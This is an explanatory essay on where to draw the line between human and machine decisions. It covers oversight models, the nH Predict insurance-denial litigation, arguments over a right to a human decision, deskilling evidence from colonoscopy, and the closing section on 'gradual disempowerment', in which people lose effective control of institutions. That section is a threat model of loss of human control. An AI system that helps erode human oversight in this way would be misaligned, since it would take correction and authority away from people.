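# Setting the Boundary Between Human and Machine Decisions: Rules, Timing and Existing Law

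## What it means for a machine to decide

Automated decision-making is the use of computer systems to make, or help make, choices otherwise left to people, such as whether to grant a loan, whom to invite to a job interview, or when to stop paying for a patient's care. Some of these systems apply rules that programmers wrote in advance. Others, including most of what is now called artificial intelligence (AI), find patterns in records of past cases and apply them to new ones. An AI agent also plans and carries out a series of actions by itself.

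Delegation means giving a machine all or part of a decision that a person used to make. The decision boundary is the resulting division, within a given activity, between what people decide and what machines decide. The deployer, the organisation that uses a system rather than the one that built it, usually draws this boundary within any limits the law sets. A machine "decides" when its output, rather than a person's judgement, settles what happens. The word implies nothing about intention or understanding. Most decisions mix machine output and human judgement, so it is often hard to tell which one settled the outcome.

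### The steps of a decision

A decision takes a series of steps, even though it can look like a single event, such as a signature or a click. An ordinary example shows these steps, that of an insurer deciding whether to keep paying for a nursing-home stay.

| Step | What it involves in the nursing-home example |
|---|---|
| Framing the question | Someone settles what to ask: does this patient still need skilled care, or has she reached her expected discharge date? |
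| Gathering facts | Staff or software collect the diagnosis, the therapy notes and the patient's living situation |
| Predicting | A clinician or a model estimates how long recovery will take |
| Weighing | Someone sets the estimate and the notes against the coverage rules |
| Authorising | Someone with the right to do so approves or refuses further payment |
| Acting | The insurer sends a notice and stops paying |
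| Hearing appeals | An outside reviewer or a judge upholds the refusal or reverses it |

An organisation can hand any one of these steps to a machine and keep the rest. In breast-cancer screening, software may do part of the predicting by flagging likely abnormalities on a scan, while a radiologist reads the image, considers the patient's history and authorises any further tests. A payments system may instead carry out payments automatically after a clerk has approved them.

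The steps can be separated, but they affect one another. If an insurer asks whether a patient still needs skilled care, her predicted length of stay is one fact among several. If it asks whether she has reached her expected discharge date, the prediction determines the answer and leaves nothing to weigh. A deployer that formally delegates only the prediction may therefore delegate the weighing as well.

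### In the loop and on the loop

People usually describe these arrangements by where the person stands relative to a "loop". At one end, the machine supplies information or recommends an action, and a person decides what to do. At the other, the machine acts and nobody can step in, an arrangement known as a human out of the loop. Between these ends, the machine stops needing a person's approval to act. In a scale of automation levels that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published in 2000, the computer at level 5 carries out its suggestion only "if the human approves". At level 6, it gives the person a limited time to veto the action, then goes ahead unless the person vetoes it.

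*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) argues that having a human in the loop differs in kind from having a human on the loop, although the two are only one level apart on paper. The argument is based on cause and effect. A human in the loop is constitutive, meaning that the process cannot produce an effective decision without that person's contribution. A human on the loop is corrective, meaning that the process produces decisions by default and the person can prevent, change or override them. The paper compares the first to a gate and the second to a switch. The practical test is whether cases pile up or all go through when the person is away.

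The test settles some cases that the spatial metaphor leaves unclear. A supervisor who watches a screen and chooses not to intervene is on the loop, because the output takes effect unless she acts. If the rules require her sign-off before anything takes effect, she is in the loop, even if the sign-off has become routine. One person can also hold several positions at once. Baum and Laux give the example of a car that needs the driver's confirmation to change lanes, picks its own route unless the driver objects, and brakes in an emergency too fast for anyone to object. The driver is in the loop for lane changes and on the loop for the route, but can influence the emergency braking only by adjusting its sensitivity beforehand.

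People can correct a system in real time, before an output takes effect. They can also read the logs later and adjust the system for future cases, but this does not help the person whose case has already been processed. Or they can set limits in advance on what the system may do. Baum and Laux expect that, for AI agents, advance limits will matter most, because agents may act too fast and on too large a scale for anyone to follow each action.

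Human oversight means monitoring a system with the power to override or stop it. Baum and Laux require an overseer to be systematically prepared for the job and able to intervene in a way that substantially reduces the risks. By this definition, someone who must click "approve" on every case but never exercises judgement is in the loop but is not overseeing the system. A well-prepared person who can stop the system may protect people better than an inattentive one who must approve each case. The same employee can both approve cases and oversee the system, but then she is checking a process that includes her own work. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when it is wrong, makes that even harder.

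With both the gate and the switch, the human's check may not be fully independent of the machine. A judge who reads a risk score alongside the case file can form her own view and compare the two. But a clinician who has spent years with a system that predicts which patients will deteriorate may have learned to recognize danger from its predictions, so that even his disagreements with it draw on what he learned from it. He can still press the button, but it is unclear how much independent checking he adds.

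Some scholars think the loop vocabulary cannot be fixed. In *Human-AI Governance (HAIG)*, Engin (2025) objects that three fixed categories cannot describe systems that their makers keep updating, or arrangements in which authority shifts with the circumstances. She proposes separate scales for who has decision authority, how far the process runs by itself, and who answers for the result. The separation is useful, though Engin concedes that robust measures for the scales do not yet exist. The causal test is cruder but easier to apply, though it does not show whether the person who must give approval makes any difference to what gets approved.

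### Who signs and who decides

Formal authority, the right on paper to make or change a decision, is different from effective authority, which is actual influence over the outcome, whoever signs. A dispute over American nursing-home care shows how much the two can differ.

In June 2019 Frances Walter, an 85-year-old woman in Wisconsin, was in a nursing home with a shattered shoulder. Security Health Plan insured her through Medicare Advantage, the privately run, taxpayer-funded alternative to the US public health insurance for older people. The insurer had hired NaviHealth to manage nursing-home care. NaviHealth's algorithm, nH Predict, estimates a patient's length of stay by comparing their diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with a database of six million earlier patients. It estimated 16.6 days for Walter.

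Casey Ross and Bob Herman, reporters at the health-news outlet STAT, used records they obtained to reconstruct what followed, in a series reprinted on The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page. NaviHealth repeatedly referred to the algorithm's predictions in its assessments of whether Walter still qualified for coverage. Two days before the denial, a NaviHealth medical director cited the 16.6 days in asserting that she had recovered too much to meet Medicare's criteria. On day 17 the insurer stopped paying. According to medical notes from that month, her pain was at the top of the scale and she could not dress herself, go to the bathroom or push a walker without help. More than a year later, a federal judge called the insurer's conclusion "at best, speculative" and held that the insurer owed her for more than three weeks of treatment.

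Of the steps in the table, the machine did the predicting, people or their employers did the authorising and the acting, and a judge heard the appeal. People held formal authority throughout, and the medical director was a human in the loop in the full causal sense. The director may have studied the notes and agreed with the estimate, although the patient's condition and the timing of the cut-off both suggest otherwise. One case cannot establish a pattern.

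The evidence about the organisation is stronger, and it comes from later years. UnitedHealth Group, the largest US health insurer, bought NaviHealth in 2020. According to internal documents that STAT obtained, NaviHealth's target for 2023 was to keep patients' stays within 1% of the days the algorithm projected. One per cent of a 16.6-day stay is about four hours, though a target averaged over a caseload would leave more room for any single patient. Former case managers said they could be disciplined or dismissed for missing the target. Physician reviewers had the final say throughout. When staff complained in 2021 that one reviewer kept overturning recommendations for more care, a supervisor replied that the reviewer "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing".

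Much of this account rests on leaked documents and former employees, most of them anonymous. But several of those employees also said the algorithm helped them understand what a patient was likely to need. They objected to how the company applied it. If they are right, managers, not the software, took effective authority away from clinicians by turning an estimate into a target and making it risky for staff to use the discretion they still formally had.

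NaviHealth rejects this description. It says the tool "is not used to make coverage determinations" and serves as a guide to the help a patient may need, while coverage decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the terms of the patient's plan. A UnitedHealthcare spokesman gave the same account in 2023, according to the Wisconsin Law Journal (2025). A senior clinical manager at NaviHealth added that the company trains its physician reviewers to read every document in a case. The company's position is consistent with STAT's finding that a physician makes the final decision, so the dispute is about effective rather than formal authority.

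### The case in court

That dispute is now before the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, though Walter's family is not among the plaintiffs. Other patients and their families sued UnitedHealth and NaviHealth in November 2023, alleging that the companies used nH Predict in place of physicians. Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of their seven claims in the court's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), because the federal Medicare Act displaces state law on the same subject. He let two claims continue, one for breach of contract and one for breach of the duty of good faith that the law reads into contracts.

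The contract claim survived because UnitedHealth wrote in its insurance documents that its "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians make decisions" on members' care. If the claim reaches judgment, the court may have to distinguish formal from effective authority by saying what a physician must do, beyond signing, to have made a decision.

According to the 2025 ruling, UnitedHealth denied any use of nH Predict. By the time the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota issued its *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) in March, the company was arguing that it had not used the tool before July 2019 and that the plaintiffs' requests rested on the "faulty premise" that the tool makes coverage determinations. The magistrate judge left that question for later. She ordered the company to hand over documents on how the tool works and whether its designers meant it to replace physicians'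 decisions, but not the tool's source code or data.

No court has yet ruled on whether nH Predict made these decisions. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gives the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to let them sue on behalf of all affected members, and the case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027. The docket has since shown mostly routine orders and a new answer from the company, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers.

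The plaintiffs allege that over 90% of appeals reverse the denial. According to the same complaint, only about 0.2% of patients appeal, and they may well have the strongest cases, so the figure doesn't establish the 90% error rate that many people cite. If both figures are accurate, appeals correct fewer than two denials in a thousand. Another widely cited figure comes from a Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for this kind of care more than doubled after it began using NaviHealth and nH Predict. Because UnitedHealth began using the company and the tool together, the timing of the increase is not enough to determine which of them caused it.

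### Where the boundary lies, and when

Many decisions could be delegated in this way. Medicare Advantage insurers ruled on nearly 50 million requests for advance approval of treatment in 2023 and denied 3.2 million, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered. The insurer Cigna is defending a suit over a system that, the complaint says, let its doctors deny claims in batches at about one a second. But a count of rulings does not show how many involved an algorithm, at which step, or whether anyone could have changed the result. Surveys that ask organisations whether they "use AI" have the same weakness, since a yes may refer to software that tidies up case notes or software that sets a discharge date.

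Two questions remain. The first is where the decision boundary should lie, meaning which steps in which activities people should keep, and whether keeping them means a signature or real influence over the outcome. The second is whether anyone can set the boundary before entrenchment, the state in which taking a decision back from a machine has become very difficult or impractical. UnitedHealth says it began using nH Predict in July 2019, and a trial on whether the tool replaced the company's doctors would come more than eight years later.

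## Why it might matter that a person decides

Suppose nH Predict had correctly predicted that Frances Walter would be well enough to go home after 16.6 days. Some would say she had no complaint, because the insurer reached the correct result and it makes no difference whether a doctor or a program produced it. Others would say the insurer still owed her a decision by a person. Anyone who writes a rule about delegation takes a side, knowingly or not. Cox (2026), in *Hardwiring Hercules?*, calls those who hold the first view machinists and those who hold the second humanists, though she allows that a scholar may belong to one camp on driving and the other on judging.

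### The arguments for a person

Someone who loses a benefit or a lawsuit usually wants to know why. Cox splits that request into a description of the facts and logic that actually produced the result, and a justification for accepting it. The person wants the two to match, which Cox calls an aligned explanation. If a judge rules against a tenant because he dislikes her clothes, then writes a sound opinion about the lease, the opinion justifies the result without describing how he reached it.

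Many machine-learning systems make decisions that people cannot fully explain. Some apply rules so numerous and entangled that even their builders cannot follow them. Others rely on a statistical pattern that people can see but cannot connect to any reason for the decision. A second program can generate a simpler explanation of how the first one works, but that explanation is only approximate.

Having a person make the final decision does not guarantee that the stated reasons describe how it was reached. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) describes a plan in Nevada for a tool to read hearing transcripts and evidence and recommend rulings on unemployment benefits, which a human referee would then sign or revise. The aim was to cut the ruling process from three hours to five minutes. A referee with five minutes may sincerely agree with a recommendation even if its stated reasons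 don't describe how either she or the tool reached the result.

In *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026), the philosopher Susienka argues that when a judge imposes a life sentence, or an insurer refuses to cover life-saving treatment, the person affected deserves a decision-maker who appreciates what is at stake in their life. She holds that a machine cannot bear this "moral weight", so delegating the decision to one fails to respect the person's dignity, even if the output is perfectly explained and every human expert agrees with it. Susienka thinks delegation also harms the people who delegate, because they stop exercising a responsibility they have for one another. Her claim covers high-stakes decisions within existing relationships, such as those between doctor and patient or judge and defendant.

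The Oxford researcher Reuben Binns has defended human judgement on the grounds of individual justice, the idea that each case should be assessed on its own merits rather than by generalising from earlier ones. Statistical systems generalise by design, and they miss any factor their designers left out. Cox describes how an algorithm wrongly halved Tammy Dobbs's care because it ignored one of her health conditions.

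Lawyers often put the objection in terms of due process, the American constitutional guarantee of fair procedure when the state takes something away from a person. Danielle Citron's *Technological Due Process* (2008), which Cox cites, collected failures of automated systems in welfare, child support and voter registration. Citron also objected that a programmer who translates a policy into code can alter it without anyone outside noticing, whereas officials who change a policy openly normally have to publish the change and hear objections.

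Finally, people want someone who can answer for the result. This is a good reason to name a responsible person, but a weaker reason to have that person decide each case. A minister can answer for a benefits system without reading the case files, much as an airline answers for its autopilots.

### A right to a better decision

In the best-known reply, *A Right to a Human Decision*, Huq (2020) examined four groups of justifications for such a right and concluded that none supports it in general. He focused on decisions that officials make in large numbers and for which good records exist, such as welfare awards and bail, and excluded most trials.

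Huq points out that people choose what a system predicts and which records it learns from, so every machine decision already contains human judgement. Someone who demands a human decision is therefore asking for human judgement after the system has classified her. Huq finds that judgement at that stage adds less than people suppose.

In *A Right to a Better Decision* (The Regulatory Review, 2024), law professor Cary Coglianese endorses Huq's argument and goes through his answers. Human officials sometimes decide without giving reasons, as when police officers stop people in the street or the US Supreme Court declines to hear an appeal. A hearing in an overloaded welfare office or criminal court may threaten a person's dignity, because a powerful stranger airs their faults, ranks them in a hurry and perhaps takes a dislike to them. An impersonal program might be less humiliating. If a tool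 makes mistakes, Huq thinks the state owes people a better tool rather than a "reliably unreliable" human review. Instead of a right to a human decision, he proposes a right, enforceable in court, to a "well-calibrated machine decision" that respects due process, privacy and equality.

In *Governing by Algorithm?* (2022), which Cox also cites, Cass Sunstein adds that algorithms can remove unwanted variation, such as when two judges given the same file set different bail. A defendant has little reason to value a human decision if the result depends on which judge was on duty. But some variation is worth keeping, because one judge may notice something real that another misses. And if a consistent system makes a mistake, it will repeat it in similar cases.

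Requiring a person to decide can lead to worse decisions. In 2018 the city of Flint, Michigan, stopped using a highly effective machine-learning tool for finding defective water pipes. According to Huq, the city did so under community pressure, and the people who then chose where to dig found bad pipes at a far lower rate. It is hard to see what dignity residents gain from having a person make these choices when the person is wrong more often.

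The reply works less well for decisions about people. Huq himself opens with Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused federal housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The error was discovered only because "one conscientious human being" looked into it. A better tool would help later applicants, but Taylor needed somewhere to live in the meantime. Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, argue more generally that people's failings as decision-makers do not show that a machine will do better, and that decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations.

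Coglianese offers commercial evidence that people can be content without a human decision-maker. eBay customers who use its automated dispute tool are apparently more likely to return than customers who never have a dispute. But someone whose benefits stop cannot go elsewhere, as a dissatisfied eBay customer can. Customer satisfaction also does not address Susienka's claim, which is about what people deserve. Overloaded courts are a harder problem for her. If a rushed official does not bear the moral weight of a decision either, her argument supports a right to an attentive human decision, which is much more expensive to provide than simply having a human decide.

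### When a judge does not know what to do

Cox thinks both sides have overlooked normative uncertainty, meaning uncertainty about what someone should do even when the facts are clear. She first uses it against the argument from explanation.

Her example is an imaginary lawsuit. A driverless car is heading out of control towards a crowded intersection. A bystander, Turner, hacks into it but can only steer it to the right, where it hits a cyclist, Primo, who sues. The judge gives each of two legal theories a 50% chance of being correct. Under one, Turner must pay because she used Primo's body as a means of saving others, while under the other, public necessity is a complete defence and Primo gets nothing. On both theories, the wrong ruling would be an obvious and serious mistake.

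Cox argues that when the options are exactly balanced, a judge may rationally toss a coin but cannot rationally say so in his opinion. "Turner wins because of public necessity" has an even chance of being right. "Turner wins because of public necessity, and I tossed a coin" is a different ruling, and it is wrong under both theories because the case has a clear answer under each. So the judge publishes the first version, which justifies the result but conceals how he reached it. Cox says the same usually happens when the odds are uneven and the judge weighs them in a more complex way. If even a conscientious judge cannot give an aligned explanation, one that both justifies the result and shows how he reached it, then a machine's failure to give one is no reason to prefer the judge.

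The argument holds only if both theories condemn the candid ruling. If judges owe the parties candour, admitting doubt might be a smaller fault than ruling confidently for the wrong side, and disclosing the doubt could then be the rational choice. Cox acknowledges that scholars disagree about whether opinions must reveal a judge's real reasons, and that judges sometimes admit to doubt.

Her example is also a hard legal case, and most delegated decisions are more like Tammy Dobbs's case than Primo's. An official who cut Dobbs's care could list the conditions used in the decision, and Dobbs could point out the missing one. Cox answers that an official's stated reasons in an easy case do not reveal which theory the official would follow in a hard one. That is true, but Dobbs needed only the list, which a suitably designed program could print as well as an official could. The need for explanation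 is therefore a good reason to forbid some opaque tools, but it does little to justify requiring that a person decide.

### What a fixed objective leaves out

Cox then uses the same uncertainty to argue against the machinists. A right to a better decision is of little use to people who do not know what would make it better. Designers usually pick an objective in advance and build a system that applies it to every case. Cox argues that this is irrational when the objective may be wrong.

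Suppose the builders of an automated judge are 90% confident in a theory that favours the defendant and 10% confident in one that favours the plaintiff. If the first theory is correct, ruling for the plaintiff would be a minor mistake. If the second is correct, ruling for the defendant would be a disaster. If the minor mistake is scored as 1 and the disaster as 100, the expected harm is 10 from ruling for the defendant and 0.9 from ruling for the plaintiff. A machine built on the first theory alone would still rule for the defendant, because it doesn't account for the chance that the theory is wrong.

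An engineer might respond by programming a machine to do the weighing. Cox points out that the scores work only if both theories measure mistakes on the same scale, that rival theories of law often do not, and that nobody has a general solution. Human judges have no solution either, but they are free to notice when the stakes in a case are unusual. Cox shows that a rational judge could use that freedom well, though Sunstein's point about variation suggests that real judges use it unevenly.

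Some systems also avoid fixed objectives. Cox describes research on "uncertain AI", in which a system starts out uncertain about what people want, acts cautiously and asks them questions. Such a system can respond to doubt, but only by involving a person again. Her criticism applies most strongly to a machine that decides every case by itself, and less to one that can recognise difficult cases and refer them to people.

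Cox proposes asking how much to decide at once. Human drivers settle some things in advance, such as not swerving for squirrels, because they have no time to deliberate on the road. A self-driving car that follows the same rule may handle the occasional kangaroo badly and still save lives overall. Courts, however, exist partly to confront hard cases, and a new case can reveal that a rule everyone accepted was wrong, which favours deciding less in advance. Huq had already excluded morally charged judgements from his argument, so his view of courts is closer to Cox's than their papers' titles suggest.

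### Facts and judgements

In *The Role of Humans in an AI-Powered World*, the security technologist Schneier (2025) proposes a simpler division. Machines should take over questions of fact once they answer them more accurately than people, and people should keep questions of judgement, especially where values conflict. He writes that anyone would choose software over doctors to read cancer tests if the software read them better. People should answer questions such as "What's the right thing to do here?", although machines might apply the rules that people settle on and send the hard cases back to them.

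Software that reads a scan typically produces a probability of cancer, and somebody must choose the probability at which to call the patient back. That choice depends on values, even though whether a tumour is malignant does not. If a missed cancer is *M* times as bad as a needless biopsy, the break-even point is 1/(1 + *M*). At *M* = 49 the clinic should recall everyone above 2%, and at *M* = 9 everyone above 10%. Two clinics with identical software could therefore treat the same patient differently without either making a factual error. Still, the same patient faces both risks, and she and her doctor want much the same thing, so a clinic can set the threshold openly in advance and leave most of the reading to the software.

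The formula also applies to a parole hearing, where *M* is how many times worse it is to release someone who reoffends than to keep someone in prison who would not have reoffended. At *M* = 4 the board detains everyone whose risk of reoffending is above 20%, and at *M* = 1 everyone above 50%. Here the two errors harm different people, the prisoner and a possible future victim, so there is no shared aim to determine *M*.

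A parole board must also choose what to treat as fair. Take an invented tool that sorts two groups with different reoffending rates:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People assessed | 100 | 100 |
| Labelled high risk | 75, of whom 45 reoffend | 25, of whom 15 reoffend |
| Labelled low risk | 25, of whom 5 reoffend | 75, of whom 15 reoffend |
| High-risk labels that prove correct | 60% | 60% |
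| Non-reoffenders labelled high risk | 30 of 50 (60%) | 10 of 70 (14%) |

The labels are equally reliable in both groups, yet a person who would not reoffend is about four times as likely to get the high-risk label in group A as in group B. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues proved in 2016 that no risk score can satisfy three such standards of fairness at once, except in special cases. Cox notes that the limit applies to human decision-makers too.

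COMPAS is an American tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. Susienka reports that it wrongly rated Black people as high risk more often than white people. Its owner, Equivant, rejects many of the criticisms of the tool, and Susienka observes that much of the dispute depends on which definition of fairness one uses.

Even with a perfect forecast, a parole board would still have to decide whether the prisoner has served long enough and how much weight to give remorse. Schneier's distinction therefore works better for the steps of a decision than for whole decisions. Parole involves more judgement than cancer screening, but in both cases some of the judgement goes into making the prediction, and a doctor or board member who sees only "high risk" may not know that.

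### What each view asks of a rule

If a human decision is valuable in itself, the natural rule is that only a person may make it, however well a machine performs. Susienka wants this rule for at least some high-stakes decisions and would let public debate settle which ones. Her argument also implies demands on the person who decides. A Nevada referee with five minutes for each ruling does not obviously bear any moral weight. If a legislature reserved decisions for people without funding the time to make them, those people would do little more than sign them.

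If the quality of the decision is what matters, the rule should set standards and let any person or machine that meets them decide. The standards Coglianese lists in The Regulatory Review include careful design, testing before use and repeated audits afterwards. A fair comparison also requires measuring how well people currently do the job. No audit can determine how many wrongful detentions are acceptable to prevent one crime. A legislature could require a named official to set and publish such thresholds, so that a person makes the value choice even where a machine handles each case.

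Many governments have endorsed a compromise in which a person reviews important algorithmic decisions and has the final say. *The right to human decision* lists the African Union, Canada, China and the European Union among them. Huq would ask whether the reviewers correct more errors than they introduce, and Susienka would ask whether they give real attention to the person concerned. Both answers depend on how reviewers behave, which researchers have tested in experiments.

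The choice between reserving decisions for people and setting quality standards will become more important as systems improve. A reserved decision stays with people until lawmakers change the rule. Under a pure quality standard, the deployer may hand a decision to a machine as soon as the machine scores better than people, and no one has to consider whether people should keep the decision for other reasons.

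## How delegated decisions become hard to take back

A deployer can usually take a decision back from a machine formally, by changing a procedure or ending a contract. How entrenched the machine's role is depends on what else the deployer would have to do by then. An insurer that drops a length-of-stay tool after a month loses little more than a month's fees. After ten years, it might also have to hire clinicians, rewrite a procedure that nobody remembers and explain to shareholders why every ruling takes longer.

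Several processes make delegated decisions harder to take back, and each needs its own remedy. Retraining staff can restore a lost skill, but it can't recover case records that a contract leaves with a supplier. Some processes take years to become noticeable, which worsens the Collingridge dilemma, in which a technology is easiest to control before anyone knows its effects.

### When review becomes the slow part

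Competitive pressure can begin as soon as a machine speeds up part of a job. Suppose a claim takes 100 minutes to process, including 20 minutes for a person to review it. If a machine cuts the other 80 minutes to 8, the claim takes 28 minutes, and review grows from 20% of the total to 71%, even though it still takes 20 minutes.

| Speed-up of the other work | Other work | Review | Total | Review's share | Gain in speed from dropping review |
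|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 min | 20 min | 100 min | 20% | 1.25 times |
| 10 times | 8 min | 20 min | 28 min | 71% | 3.5 times |
| 20 times | 4 min | 20 min | 24 min | 83% | 6 times |
| 100 times | 0.8 min | 20 min | 20.8 min | 96% | 26 times |

If review takes a share *r* of the original time and the machine speeds up the rest by a factor *s*, the whole process takes *r* + (1 − *r*)/*s* of the original time. That fraction can't fall below *r*, so with review at 20%, the process can't run more than five times as fast. Computer engineers call this limit Amdahl's law. A manager who has paid for a hundredfold speedup gets less than a fivefold one, and can easily see that the reviewers are the reason.

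Dropping review saves the same 20 minutes, and so the same wages, per claim in every row. The pressure to drop it grows only where speed or volume is rewarded, for instance when a rival answers customers within minutes or a backlog is waiting. In an eight-hour day, the machine's part of the process could supply 60 claims, but one reviewer can check only 24. The employer can pay for one and a half more reviewers, cut each review to 8 minutes, or check only 40% of claims. It can also buy a second program that summarises the file for the reviewer, but this delegates part of the review itself. Nevada's plan for five-minute unemployment rulings kept the referee but cut most of the time she had for each case.

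Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that competition is central to how people lose influence. An organisation that keeps slower people in a process loses ground to one that does not, even if both would prefer to keep them. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, extends this into a feedback loop in which institutions bypass human judgement because they see it as an expensive bottleneck. Each bypass leaves them less able to exercise judgement, which makes the next one look more sensible. In his simulation, human capacity falls past the point of recovery within 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 with safeguards such as a right to contest decisions. These timescales depend on his assumptions about a future in which machines match people at most work, and do not predict what will happen in any existing institution.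 The loop itself is plausible wherever the reward for speed is large.

A rule that binds every competitor can relieve competitive pressure. If all insurers must have a doctor spend 20 minutes reviewing each refusal, none loses customers by doing so, but an insurer that promises this alone may. Public bodies seldom have rivals, but they face pressure from waiting lists and finance ministries, and a rule requiring review doesn't give them the money to hire reviewers.

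### Whether people lose the skill

The best-known evidence that people get worse at a task after sharing it with a machine comes from colonoscopy. A doctor inspects the bowel through a camera for adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer, and software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Four Polish centres introduced such software in late 2021 as part of a trial that switched it on for some dates and off for others. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) compared examinations done without the software in the three months or so before its arrival with those in the three months after. They left out each centre's first 100 examinations after the software arrived, while doctors were getting used to it.

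The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had 27.6 years of experience on average. Before the software arrived, they found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%). After it arrived, they did so in 145 of 648 examinations performed without it (22.4%). The fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) persisted when the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

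The study, published in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, did not assign the before and after periods at random, and other things changed between them. Poland suspended its bowel-screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. Examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, including those done with the software. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), suggested that the heavier workload could explain the lower detection rate. Detection rates also fell most at the centres where they had been highest, as would happen if those initial rates had been unusually high by chance. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per examination hardly changed.

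Marcin Romańczyk, who conducted the study, told Rogelberg (2025), a reporter at Fortune, that the result surprised him and that he suspected overreliance on the software. His team's reasoning fits that explanation better than the "deskilling" in the paper's title. To rule out ordinary drift over time, Budzyń and colleagues argue that the skills of such experienced doctors were unlikely to change much in so short a period. If so, a few months of using AI were unlikely to weaken those skills much either. Doctors who expect the software to mark each growth may instead look less carefully when they work without it.

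*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, June 2026), a Norwegian trial, fits that reading. Yuichi Mori is an author of both studies. The trial followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had the software, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before, 26.7% during and 27.2% after. The rate for the seven less experienced doctors rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with the software and fell to 36.3% after its removal, but the remaining gain disappeared once the researchers adjusted for which doctor had performed each examination. The trial therefore found no lasting gain or loss of skill.

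The Polish doctors were still using the software on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss, if it is real, may fade once doctors stop using the software. They also cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, published in 2026, in which unassisted detection did not decline after the software was introduced. However, the doctors may have improved over that time for other reasons.

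The Norwegian trial does not rule out a moderate loss. For the experienced doctors, its confidence interval includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the one in the Polish study. The doctors estimated polyp sizes by eye, and three of the less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. The review *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* reasonably describes the studies as inconsistent.

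All the doctors in the Polish and Norwegian studies had learned the job before the software arrived. Even the least experienced Norwegian had done 100 colonoscopies. Neither study can therefore show what happens to doctors who train with the software from the start and never learn to search without it. Switching the software off for a while may restore attention that has lapsed, but a hospital whose staff never learned the skill has to find people who can still teach it.

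The obvious precaution is to schedule work without AI. The doctors in the Polish study already had regular days without it, however, and their detection rate fell on those days, so longer periods might work better. Hospitals could also measure unassisted performance from time to time, so that they would at least know how much it had declined.

### What is left to go back to

Individual skill is of little use to an organisation that no longer employs the people who have it. Employers often delegate to save money, and much of the saving comes from not replacing staff who leave. Forms, manuals and telephone lines disappear too. Kulveit and colleagues add that the decline can start before delegation does, through what they call anticipatory disinvestment. If a hospital expects software to read scans within ten years, it has less reason to train a radiologist now, and a student has less reason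 to become one. The resulting shortage of radiologists could then become a reason to buy the software, even if it turned out worse than expected.

Organisations can slow this loss by paying people to keep doing some cases by hand. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration similarly urged airlines to let pilots fly manually more often, because constant use of automatic systems could weaken their ability to recover a plane in trouble. A benefits office could keep a small team that decides a random share of claims from scratch. The team would look wasteful in years when nothing went wrong, and would be an easy target for cuts.

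Dependence on a supplier can outlast a public scandal. In 2019 the English High Court found that Horizon, the accounting system that Fujitsu supplied to the Post Office, had faults that could create false shortfalls in branch accounts. The Post Office had prosecuted hundreds of branch managers over such shortfalls. It was still running its branches on Horizon more than five years after the judgment, and it extended Fujitsu's contract while work on a replacement fell behind. Horizon kept the accounts and people decided whom to prosecute, so the comparison with a system that makes decisions is imperfect. But an insurer whose supplier holds the software and the records of past cases would face the same obstacle to leaving. A deployer has much more bargaining power before it signs, when it can insist on the right to export its data and on documents good enough for a competitor to take over.

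Habit is harder to notice because it does no harm at first. Staff stop asking why the screen shows a particular figure, deadlines shrink to fit the machine's speed, and customers come to expect an answer the same day. A person who then wants to think for a week has to justify the delay. Managers can reverse some of this easily, for example by asking reviewers to record their own view before they see the machine's, but customers' expectations are harder to change.

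Finally, some people come to gain from the new arrangement. Managers at NaviHealth had a target that tied patients' stays to the algorithm's projections, so a clinician who departed from the tool hurt her managers' results. Whole industries can also come to benefit. Jedlička (2026) notes in *Why do we need social singularity?* that the success of the Manhattan Project, which built the first nuclear weapons, helped create a network of companies, laboratories and government agencies with a stake in further military research. Retraining and better contracts do not help when the people in charge prefer to keep the system. Someone outside it, such as a court or a regulator, has to be able to overrule them.

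### From single delegations to collective control

Kulveit and colleagues ask what happens if this goes on everywhere at once. Their account of catastrophic risk from AI requires neither a hostile machine nor the sudden seizure of power that many other accounts describe. They start by observing that economies, states and cultures serve human interests partly because they cannot run without people. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and companies need workers and customers. People can withhold this cooperation, which gives them influence beyond their votes and purchases.

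Suppose a ministry automates its benefit rulings, employers automate most office work, and publishers fill their sites with machine-written articles. Each decision may make sense for the organization that makes it. But the ministry now has fewer officials who could refuse an unlawful instruction, the government relies less on taxes from wages, and fewer people write the articles that inform voters about these changes. The losses reinforce one another, since companies that profit from automation can use the money to influence the laws that govern it. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could keep their formal rights but lose effective authority over these institutions as a whole, with no realistic way of getting it back.

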